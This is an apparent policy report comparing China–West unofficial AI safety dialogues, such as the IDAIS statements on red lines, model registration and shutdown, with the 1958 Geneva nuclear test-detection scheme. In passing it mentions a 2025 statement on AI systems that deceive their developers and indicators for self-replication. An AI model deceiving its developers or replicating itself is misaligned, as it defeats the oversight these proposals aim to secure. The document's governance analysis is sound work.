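# What AI scientist dialogues between China and the West have ready for governments after an AI crisis

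## Who is writing these proposals, and what would make one ready?

Since 2019, scientists and security experts from China and Western countries have met unofficially to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and write down what their governments might agree on. Their texts propose limits on what AI systems may do, a duty to tell governments about powerful models, and ways for governments to warn each other when something goes wrong. None of these texts is law. To judge whether officials could use one at short notice, this section compares them with a scheme for detecting nuclear tests that Western and Soviet-bloc scientists agreed on in Geneva in 1958.

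The short notice would come from an AI shock, a sudden event such as a damaging incident or a leap in capability that makes governments look for an urgent response. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who has signed several of the texts, spoke to the New York Times about this problem in September 2024. She asked "who are you going to call?" if a catastrophe came in six months, or if someone found models starting to improve themselves. Her comments appear in *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against 'Catastrophic Risks'*, reprinted by Portside.

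Government officials already have little time to develop policy ideas themselves. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one of the dialogues, says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government cannot sit through hundred-hour discussions or write fifty-page studies of every issue, and that they rely on outside experts to scope out directions. A crisis would leave even less time, and officials may adopt a poor proposal because it is already written. That is a good reason to examine these proposals before anyone needs them.

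### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II means unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, many of them former officials. In Edelman's account, the participants explore ideas and leave policy to governments, which keep "total deniability" about the results and can adopt some of them or none. This lets experts try out wording that no serving diplomat could risk, but their proposals don't commit any government.

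The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which began bringing together scientists from East and West in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits them with influencing several arms control treaties and presents the AI dialogues as a similar effort. Gardels is not an independent observer, having co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted one of the AI meetings.

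Track I talks on AI have been irregular. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue in November 2023, and the Biden administration tried it once. Ryan Hass, a former US official who is Edelman's interviewer on the podcast, calls that attempt "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September the two governments had agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Track II participants can now take their texts to official talks, an option they lacked for most of the period since 2019.

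### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Five of the joint texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

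- At Ditchley Park near Oxford, in October 2023, the four conveners and 15 others signed a call for model registration and red lines ahead of the first AI Safety Summit; the announcement, Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), mentions no official who received it.
- In Beijing, in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a list of red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to show, and presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).
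- In Venice, in September 2024, the signatories turned to emergency preparedness and presented their statement to policy experts and former heads of state, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) records.
- In Shanghai, in July 2025, scientists and governance experts signed a statement on AI systems that deceive their developers and took it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, according to the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.
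- In London, in April 2026, the conveners and other experts signed a statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse; Tsinghua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), mentions no officials who received it.

The Safe AI Forum runs the series with a different local partner each time. The forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, a US research non-profit, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. One of its funders is the Packard Foundation, a US charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

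The Chinese signatories probably have easier access to their government than the American signatories have to theirs. Some of the Chinese scientists work at state-funded institutions that advise the government, according to Portside's reprint. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The lists of signatories that International Dialogues on AI Safety publishes for the first four meetings also include two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who signed in Shanghai. This state-affiliated institute is important in Chinese safety evaluation and standard-setting, according to *World AI Conference Recap*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation whose head signed the same statement. Most Western signatories are academics or work for non-profits, and a few work for companies such as Anthropic. A serving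 official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, but nobody on the four lists appears with a post in the US government.

It is hard to establish how widely the statements circulated after that. The organisers do not name the Chinese officials they briefed. Concordia AI names two officials who met Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and signatory, around the time of the Shanghai meeting: Chen Jining, the city's Party Secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. It adds that the official summaries do not reveal which risks they discussed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), the city's notice of the Chen meeting, does not mention the statement. Zhang, a convener, has said that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy and regulation,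 but the announcement that quotes him gives no example of such a rule.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

An older dialogue deals with AI in national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University have convened it since 2019. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two teams of experts meet quietly in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. By February 2024 they had met nine times.

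The teams agree that weapons that use AI should comply with international law, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agree that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

They are also compiling a glossary, and this groundwork can be slow. For the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to write common ones. Officials in a crisis could use such a glossary to see where the same word means different things in Washington and Beijing, but they would still have to write the shared definition themselves.

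### Three kinds of paper

A joint statement is signed by people from both sides. Examples include the five IDAIS statements and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which came from a dialogue between former officials and experts from both countries in Beijing in October 2025. A joint statement is evidence that informed people in both countries could accept the same wording, but it doesn't bind any government, even if it is titled an agreement. The wording also tends to be general because everyone has to sign it.

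Papers by individual participants can be far more exact, because nobody on the other side has to approve them. The Brookings article on its dialogue with Tsinghua suggests topics for official talks, but carries a notice that it represents only its authors' views. The risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 is more technical, with red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication. Researchers from the laboratory have signed IDAIS statements, but those signatures do not commit Bengio or Russell to the framework's indicators, so an official who put the framework forward would be presenting a Chinese proposal.

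Research agendas list what scientists still need to find out. Singapore has organised two meetings to produce them. Representatives from 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended the first in April 2025, and Euronews (2025) describes the resulting "Singapore Consensus" as a list of research proposals. A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Broad attendance is easier to get at meetings like these because a government that agrees to study a problem has not agreed to limit its own laboratories. In the weeks after a crisis, the agendas are mainly useful for identifying which measurements do not yet exist.

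### Six questions, and how the Ditchley statement answers them

In this report, a proposal is ready if it is specific enough for governments to negotiate over. Six questions test this. The Ditchley statement of 2023 is a convenient text to try them on because it is the oldest IDAIS statement and covers many topics in six short paragraphs.

The signatories judge that AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They recommend compulsory registration with the government for the creation, sale or use of any model above "a certain capability threshold", including open-source copies and derivatives. They also want governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of the most advanced models. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after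 release. Requiring these predictions is a good idea because a regulator could later compare them with what happened.

The signatories then call for red lines. If a system crosses one, its operators must immediately shut down the system and every copy of it. Before releasing a system, developers should show regulators that it will not cross the lines, and for the most advanced models they should also show this during training. Finally, the signatories say that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and that governments should fund safety and governance research in at least the same proportion.

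| Question | What a ready text would contain | What the Ditchley statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is banned or required? | A description that an inspector could apply to a particular model | A fairly clear duty to register; red lines with no list of what they forbid |
| At what threshold? | A figure or a test score | "A certain capability threshold", with no figure |
| By what measurement, and with what error? | A named test, with its rates of false alarms and missed cases | Nothing |
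| Who checks, and with what access? | A named body and a list of what it may see | Independent auditors and national regulators, with no terms of access |
| What follows a breach? | A stated consequence, and who orders it | Immediate shutdown for crossing a red line; no penalty for failing to register |
| Is there a text that officials could table? | Draft articles with parties and duties | A public statement in English and Chinese |

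The empty cell in the third row is the most serious of these gaps, because it is a missing measurement, which is harder to supply than a missing number. Negotiators who agree on what to count can settle a number in days, perhaps by splitting the difference. Before they can use a new measurement, somebody has to invent the test, try it on real systems and find out how often it is wrong.

The answer on breaches is less firm than it looks. The signatories ask governments to cooperate to "instantiate and preserve" the capacity for rapid shutdown, which implies that governments did not yet have it. It is hard to see how they could get it for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because copies may be on private machines in many countries.

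The English and Chinese versions also differ. In the English version, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will stay within the red lines. In the Chinese version, they "must" (必须) prove it to obtain the regulator's approval, which reads more like a licensing system. Neither version indicates which one prevails. This hardly matters for a public appeal, but a government lawyer would have to settle it before the text could go any further.

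### Ready and negotiable

A proposal is negotiable if both sides could accept the principle and bargain over the details. This is separate from readiness, and a proposal can have either property without the other.

Suppose experts draft a ten-page agreement on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each country must give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors from the other country live at every large data centre and read the electricity meters and chip logs. An annex states that the inspectors' estimates may be wrong by 10 per cent either way. If one country breaches the agreement, the other may suspend its own duties. The draft is ready because it answers all six questions, and a diplomat could propose it immediately. But it is not negotiable, because neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to house the other's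 inspectors beside its most valuable computers.

Suppose the experts cut the ten pages to one sentence, in which each government promises to tell the other about "significant" training runs. The sentence is negotiable, since both governments could probably accept it in principle and work out the details later. But it is far from ready, because it doesn't define "significant" or include a way for either government to find out about a run the other hadn't disclosed.

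A shock would mainly affect negotiability, and could raise or lower it. A frightened government might admit inspectors it had refused a month earlier, or break off contact with a rival it blamed for the incident. Readiness depends on work that experts have to do beforehand. In the invented case, the 10 per cent error figure would come from months of trials on working data centres, and a government that changed its mind overnight would still have to wait for the results.

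## What did scientists have ready in 1958?

Experts had done some of this advance work by the summer of 1958. For several years, the United States had run stations to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and its scientists knew how well most of the instruments worked. They knew much less about explosions deep underground, because they had recorded only one. Western and Soviet-bloc scientists drew on this equipment and these measurements to design the Geneva system, a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests. Governments wanted it so that they could ban tests and catch anyone who broke the ban.

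### Fallout and the first underground test

In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Bravo spread radioactive fallout over a Japanese fishing boat. One man died and several others fell seriously ill, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer if testing in the atmosphere continued. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted nuclear weapons development, argued that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

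By the mid-1950s both superpowers accepted that they should at least discuss a nuclear test ban. Soviet diplomats wanted to stop testing before anyone set up controls, because they thought inspections would help American spies. American diplomats wanted controls first, because they feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could test in secret. At talks in London in 1957, the Soviet side offered to accept control posts on its territory and agreed to a British suggestion that technical experts study how to monitor a ban.

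Fallout also gave weapons scientists a reason to test underground. In 1956 the Livermore weapons laboratory had to delay tests by up to three weeks to wait for suitable winds. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion under the Nevada desert, and for the first time kept all the radioactive products in the ground. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. An underground test that releases no fallout also leaves nothing in the air for a foreign government to collect.

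### The American study of early 1958

In January 1958 the National Security Council, the US president's main forum for defence and foreign policy, ordered a study of whether anyone could monitor a halt to nuclear testing. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, chaired a panel of eleven from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

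The panel started from the stations that already surrounded the Soviet Union. Its appendix on detection, published with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958), describes ten stations for sound waves, nine for earth tremors and eight for radio pulses, and laboratories that analysed radioactive debris. With these, the United States had a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting and identifying an explosion of 10 kilotons or more in the Soviet Union or China, if it happened at or near the surface or in the lower atmosphere. At 3 kilotons the chance fell to 30 per cent. Analysts could also detect a 10-kiloton explosion deep underground, but they could not tell that it was nuclear.

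To catch smaller tests, the panel proposed about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, occasional flights over both countries, and mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious sites. The network would take about two years to become fully operational, according to the working group's report to the National Security Council. Richards and Zavales put the number of stations in the Soviet Union at 24, which does not match the panel's text. The CIA's member thought far fewer stations, together with ground inspections, would deter the Soviet Union from a significant programme of secret tests.

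The panel had data from only one underground explosion, Rainier, and there was a dispute over how far away it had been detected. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had picked up the explosion no more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After seismologists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. That recording shows many other wiggles of about the same size that day, so an analyst who did not already know when Rainier had gone off would have had little reason to pick out the one attributed to it.

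Other experts also could not settle how well instruments could detect underground explosions. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published answers from 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists. Some thought instruments could detect these explosions, some thought they could detect only certain ones, and others refused to generalise. They also disagreed on how large a signal an explosion of a given size would produce. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history that draws on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists, reports that the National Security Council spent about 45 minutes on the panel's work. It spent about five of those minutes on detection and the rest on how a ban would affect American and Soviet military strength.

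### Two governments commission a report

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The Soviets had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. The announcement still put his government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

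On 8 April Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political question which scientists could not answer. Eisenhower wrote again on 28 April, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow once the experts had finished, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, and neither government cleared up the difference.

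The conference was official from the start. In letters published with the UN's *Rapport de la conférence d'experts* (1958), both governments state that they arranged it through diplomatic notes in April, May and June, and that the experts submitted the report to them. The scientists behind IDAIS, by contrast, organized their own meetings.

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July and closed on 21 August, after 30 sessions. James Fisk, an American physicist, led a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet delegation, and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own delegations. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the US State Department sent three fairly junior observers. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told the American experts to treat their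 work as purely scientific, but did not tell them how large a secret explosion the United States could tolerate missing.

### What each method could catch

The experts first agreed on what each detection method could do. Herbert Scoville, who had been the CIA's member on Bethe's panel, describes their conclusions and the arguments behind them in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (1959), an article for the agency's journal.

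**Sound waves.** An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave that sensitive microphones can detect from far away. Each American station had four microphones at the corners of a square six to ten miles across. The wave reached them at slightly different times, which let analysts work out its direction. The experts agreed that this method could measure and locate a one-kiloton explosion up to an altitude of 30 or perhaps 50 kilometres. In the ocean, instruments could detect even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. But meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances can produce similar signals, and the method does not work for underground explosions.

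The Soviet delegation had calculated much longer ranges from theory. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 measurements from real tests and showed that the practical ranges were far shorter. The Soviet scientists accepted the Western text with small changes, which they could do partly because the measurements existed.

Only radioactive debris proves beyond doubt that an explosion was nuclear. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could collect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion at an altitude of up to 10 kilometres, but only 5 to 20 days afterwards. By then, the wind made it hard to tell where the explosion had happened. Aircraft could find the cloud after two to five days and determine the explosion's place and time more precisely. A deep underground test leaves its debris in a small pocket of rock, where neither ground posts nor aircraft can collect it.

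Soviet delegates resisted the use of aircraft to detect tests for several weeks, probably because they feared aerial spying. Western scientists cited two small explosions in Nevada that aircraft had detected and ground stations had missed. Under the compromise, aircraft would mainly sample air over the oceans. If other instruments detected a possible test over land, the country concerned would fly its own aircraft along a route fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board.

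Underground explosions send out seismic waves, but so do earthquakes. To tell them apart, the experts relied on first motion, the direction in which the ground first moves at a distant station. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others, so the ground at some stations first moves down. If the first movement is clearly downward at any station, the event was an earthquake.

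This test cannot show that an event was an explosion, because even if every station records an upward movement, the cause may be an earthquake whose downward movement reached places without a good instrument. Background tremors can also hide the first movement. The experts concluded that at least five well-placed stations needed a strong signal to rule out an explosion for 90 per cent of earthquakes. For one-kiloton events, this would take unusually quiet stations within 1,000 kilometres.

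One remedy is to use several instruments at each post. A wave from a distant event comes up from deep in the earth and reaches all the instruments at almost the same time, so their signals add up. Local tremors travel sideways and reach the instruments at different times, so they partly cancel out. Using *N* instruments makes the signal clearer by a factor of √*N*. The four at each existing American station double the clarity, and the ten or so planned for each Geneva post would roughly triple it.

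**Radio signals.** Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion on or above the ground knock electrons out of the air, and the moving charges give off a short radio pulse. The pulse travels at the speed of light, so it can be used to time the explosion precisely. Lightning makes similar pulses, and beyond about 1,000 kilometres it was hard to tell the two apart. The American stations recorded millions of lightning pulses, so analysts searched the radio film only when another method had already given them a time to check.

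A tester might also block the gamma rays. One American scientist cited a case where this had worked, but then had to admit that the explosion was under 75 feet of earth. The Soviet delegates found this very funny, and according to Scoville they never fully accepted that shielding was possible, even after they saw better evidence.

The experts did not recommend any equipment for detecting explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres, because neither side gave any sign of having detected one. They did discuss satellites and disturbances in the upper atmosphere. A Saturday meeting on the wording of the section about these explosions was planned for a few minutes but ran from ten in the morning until after eight in the evening.

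Secrecy limited all these discussions, as neither side would reveal how well its own detection network worked. Late in the conference Fedorov announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in the current American series in the Pacific, of which Washington had announced only 14. The Americans had planned and attempted 32, but two had failed, so the Western scientists concluded that his figure came from something other than detecting the explosions, perhaps ships listening to American radio traffic.

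### How many posts?

The size of the network depended mostly on the need to tell underground tests from earthquakes, because underground tests were the hardest to identify. It also depended on how small an explosion the network had to detect, which was a choice that could not be derived from physics. The experts considered three designs.

| Design | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
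|---|---|---|
| Fedorov's proposal | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, identifies 5 per cent of explosions at 1 kiloton, 50 per cent at 5 and 90 per cent at 20 |
| Calculation by Harold Brown and Richard Latter, two young American physicists | About 650 | Identifies 90 per cent at 1 kiloton |
| Proposal by William Penney, the head of the British team | 160 to 170 on land, and about 10 ships | Clears about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few at 1 kiloton |

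Fedorov spaced his posts by the range of sound waves and also planned to use existing earthquake stations. The Western scientists refused to depend on stations run by a possible violator. Anyone could swap a few wires in a seismograph to make an upward movement appear as a downward one, and an explosion would pass for an earthquake.

Brown and Latter showed that lowering the limit from five kilotons to one would require almost four times as many posts, spaced roughly half as far apart. Fedorov made it clear that the Soviet Union would not accept so many. Penney presented his compromise on 5 August. By Soviet calculations, a five-kiloton network needed only 130 posts, but the Soviet delegation accepted the Western figure on 11 August.

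The experts recommended 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 on ships. Some accounts include the ships and give a total of 170 to 180, the figure in newspaper headlines. The regional figures in the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, a news summary from the time, add up to 170 posts on land: 37 in Asia, 24 in North America, 16 each in South America and Africa, 7 in Australia, 6 in Europe, 4 in Antarctica and 60 on islands. Scoville expected 15 to 20 of the land posts to be in the Soviet Union.

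Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. Where earthquakes were rare, they would stand about 1,700 kilometres apart on land and 2,000 to 3,500 in ocean areas. Each land post would use all the main methods and need about 30 specialists, plus supporting staff. The land posts alone would have employed around 5,000 specialists.

The network would have a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions as small as one kiloton in the air and in the open ocean. It could also detect a one-kiloton explosion underground, but usually could not distinguish it from an earthquake.

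### From earthquakes to inspections

In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event. The number of events that might need one depends on how many earthquakes a year are as strong as the smallest explosion of interest, and what share of them the stations can rule out.

Bethe's panel had worked through this for the Soviet Union and China. It counted about 2,500 earth disturbances a year with signals like those of a one-kiloton explosion or more. With about 45 well-placed seismic stations in the Soviet Union, analysts could positively identify 88 per cent as earthquakes. The remaining 12 per cent came to 300 events:

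2,500 × (1 − 0.88) = 300

If governments were willing to ignore anything below five kilotons, the list shrank to about 35 a year.

The Geneva experts had to cover the whole world with far fewer posts in the Soviet Union than the panel had wanted, so they set the limit for good identification at five kilotons. They estimated that 20 to 100 events a year above this limit would remain unidentified. Richards and Zavales attribute the lower figure to the Soviet side and the higher one to the Americans.

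The estimates of 20 and 100 unidentified events a year can both come from the same 90 per cent success rate. If the stations fail to identify one earthquake in ten, 20 unidentified events imply 200 earthquakes a year as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and 100 imply 1,000. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how strong such an earthquake has to be. Only the Rainier test, a third of that size, could help them answer this. If a five-kiloton explosion produced a weaker signal than they thought, many more small earthquakes would match it, and the number of suspicious events would grow in proportion.

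Below five kilotons, there were too many unidentified seismic events for inspectors to visit every site. The historian Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the conference estimated there were 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The network could rule out explosions for only a small percentage of the events near one kiloton, so thousands would probably have remained unidentified. Scoville proposed inspecting some of them at random to deter secret tests.

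Suppose inspectors visited one in five of these smaller events and always recognised a test site. A country that tested once would have a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Weapons designers usually need more than one test, and over five tests the chance of being caught at least once would rise to about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵).

But inspectors might not recognise the site of an explosion. Seismic stations would locate an event to within about five miles, which would leave nearly 80 square miles to search. Inspectors would look for fresh tunnels, mine shafts and signs of heavy supply traffic, and might then have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the explosion had been took more than two months to find any radioactive material. A hundred such searches a year would have been a very large task, and the experts'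 report contains little about how to carry them out.

### What the experts left to the politicians

Fedorov wanted the report to cover staffing, and suggested that one or two foreign controllers at each post would be enough. He also suggested that the first posts should go up in Australia, Africa, the Pacific and the territories of the three nuclear powers. The Western scientists refused to discuss either idea because they considered both political. The report therefore gives the number of specialists per post but not their nationalities, and the number of posts per continent but not the countries.

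The experts also left it unclear who could order an inspection. Western scientists wanted fixed criteria, with any unexplained signal above a certain size leading to an inspection. The Soviet side wanted an international commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. Under the agreed text, the "international control organ" *can* send a team to a suspicious event. Western governments could therefore expect inspections of every unidentified event, while the Soviet government could expect to block them.

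Scoville thought Soviet acceptance of inspections in principle was perhaps the most important concession of the conference. He probably overestimated its value. He judged the network adequate only if later talks protected the principle, and a government with a veto could accept the principle without ever admitting an inspector.

The scientists paid little attention to the deliberate concealment of explosions. Latter, Brown and a Defense Department scientist described ways to shield or disguise them, but the report mentions these only in passing. Bethe argued that nobody could muffle an underground explosion enough to weaken its seismic waves significantly. His argument, like much of the seismic discussion, was largely theoretical.

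Nobody with political authority on the American side had approved the five-kiloton limit. Fisk asked Washington whether the risk left by Penney's network was acceptable, but could not get an answer. He also suggested that the report describe all three designs with their strengths and weaknesses so that governments could choose, but Fedorov would agree only to a report with a single design. The scientists therefore made a national security decision that their governments had not made.

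### Eisenhower's statement of 22 August

Several days before the conference ended, Fisk and Penney told their leaders that an agreement was likely, and a small group of senior officials in Washington prepared a response. The State Department wanted to propose talks, partly to satisfy public opinion and partly to test Soviet intentions. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission believed a test ban on its own would endanger American security.

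Eisenhower issued the resulting compromise on 22 August, one day after the conference closed. He offered to begin negotiations on 31 October to end testing and set up a control system "on the basis of the experts' report". Once talks began, the United States would stop its tests for a year unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. It might then extend the halt one year at a time if the inspection system was working and the two sides were making progress on other major arms control measures. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had insisted on the arms control condition. The British government issued a similar statement.

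The experts' design became the starting point for diplomacy before the report appeared in London on 30 August. The conference's communiqué called the system workable and effective "with certain capabilities and limitations". Time magazine described it as "nearly trickproof", but this was not true for underground tests.

### How ready was the scheme?

The six questions from the Ditchley example give the following results for the Geneva scheme.

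| Question | What the scheme contained in August 1958 |
|---|---|
| What exactly is banned or required? | A detailed list of posts, equipment and flights for governments to accept; the terms of the ban itself left to diplomats |
| At what threshold? | One kiloton in the air and open ocean; five kilotons for good identification underground; no agreed equipment for high altitudes |
| By what measurement, and with what error? | Four main methods, with first motion as the test for earthquakes; about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes cleared at five kilotons, and 20 to 100 events a year left over |
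| Who checks, and with what access? | An international organ with posts, observers on aircraft and site visits; no rule on the nationality of staff or on who orders a visit |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing, since the experts dealt only with detection |
| Is there a text that officials could table? | An agreed technical report of 53 pages, but no draft treaty |

The page count comes from the UN's catalogue entry for the *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). Such a report could serve as a technical annex to a treaty, but diplomats would still have to write the articles on the ban, the control organ and violations.

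The scheme is furthest ahead of the Ditchley statement in the third row, as the statement contains no measurements. A negotiator in 1958 could calculate how many more posts a lower limit would require, or how many inspections a higher limit would save. These calculations drew on hundreds of observations for explosions in the air and on the Rainier test for explosions underground. New American tests that autumn put the underground estimates in doubt.

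## What happened to the 1958 scheme once governments negotiated on it?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened test-ban talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and spent the first three weeks arguing about the agenda. The Soviet delegation then offered a draft treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' network to check compliance. The Western delegations rejected it, partly because it set up no organisation to run the network. By the Christmas recess the three governments had agreed on a seven-member control commission, with a permanent seat for each of them, but not on whether any one of them could veto its actions.

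All three had tested heavily that autumn. The American series in Nevada, Hardtack II, ended the day before the talks opened. Two of its underground explosions, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, were large enough for seismologists to study in detail. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the new data undercut the experts' report.

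### Why the suspicious earthquakes multiplied

Seismologists rate underground disturbances by magnitude, a scale on which each unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the waves, and they average the readings of several stations. In the summer of 1958 they put the Rainier test at magnitude 4.25, using seven nearby stations and ignoring three others in the same area that had recorded nothing. The Logan and Blanca tests then showed that the seven stations gave unusually strong readings. Jacobson and Stein recount that American scientists therefore lowered their estimate for Rainier to 4.06.

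Because the signal was weaker, more small earthquakes resembled a test. For an explosion of a given size, Wadsworth reported about twice as many such earthquakes as the experts had assumed.

First motion also proved harder to read. It had to be three times as strong as the background tremors, not twice as strong, as analysts had previously thought. If the tremors hid the upward movement from an explosion, an analyst might see only the downward swing that followed and mistake the explosion for an earthquake.

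American scientists concluded that the number of unidentified events at five kilotons would rise by a factor of ten or more. Twice as many earthquakes cannot explain this by themselves. For the number of unidentified events to grow tenfold, the share of earthquakes that the stations failed to identify would have to rise from 10 per cent to about 50 per cent. A panel under the science administrator Lloyd Berkner later published these estimates for the world's continents:

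| Unidentified earthquakes a year | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20 to 100 | No figure | No figure |
| Same network, new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Network with better equipment and methods | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The network would leave 60 events unidentified at 20 kilotons, which is within the range the experts had given for 5 kilotons. American officials therefore said the threshold had risen from 5 to 20 kilotons.

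To improve the scheme, the Panel on Seismic Improvement suggested in its first report that the ten instruments at each post be replaced with about 100. By the square-root rule, this should make signals about three times clearer, but the panel expected an improvement of only 1.5 to 2.5 times, presumably because instruments placed in the same area would pick up some of the same tremors. The panel also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart, about 35 for every manned post. Tsarapkin objected that the people who installed and checked the stations could spy.

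Two Soviet scientists replied in Pravda that the correction to Rainier was within the margin of error. They were right, since the correction was 0.19 and the margin was 0.4 either way. But the experts could have taken the same margin as a warning in August. American estimates at the time were that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above 4.0. At that rate, an error of 0.4 makes the number of matching earthquakes about 2.6 times too high or too low. The experts' range of 20 to 100 was wide enough to cover most of that error. It seems to have made no allowance for a mistake in the 90 per cent identification rate, which turned out to cause most of the trouble.

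Eisenhower insisted on telling the Soviet government and the public about the data. His officials offered no proposal for dealing with the problem, because several in the State Department doubted that the agencies could agree on a reasonable one. Wadsworth later wrote that the announcement "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered". Tsarapkin accused the Americans of seeking ten times as many inspections and refused for months to let experts examine the data. He argued that the 1958 report was the agreed basis for the talks and that the control organisation could consider new findings once a treaty existed.

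### Hiding a bomb in a large hole

After the Conference of Experts, Edward Teller, by then director of the Livermore laboratory, asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to look for ways to cheat the network. Albert Latter of RAND found one that became known as decoupling.

An ordinary underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a much bigger wall. If the pressure is too low to deform the rock permanently, the wall gives slightly and springs back, sending out a far weaker wave. Hans Bethe had argued the opposite in 1958, but he accepted Latter's reasoning when he heard it in January 1959, even though he supported a test ban.

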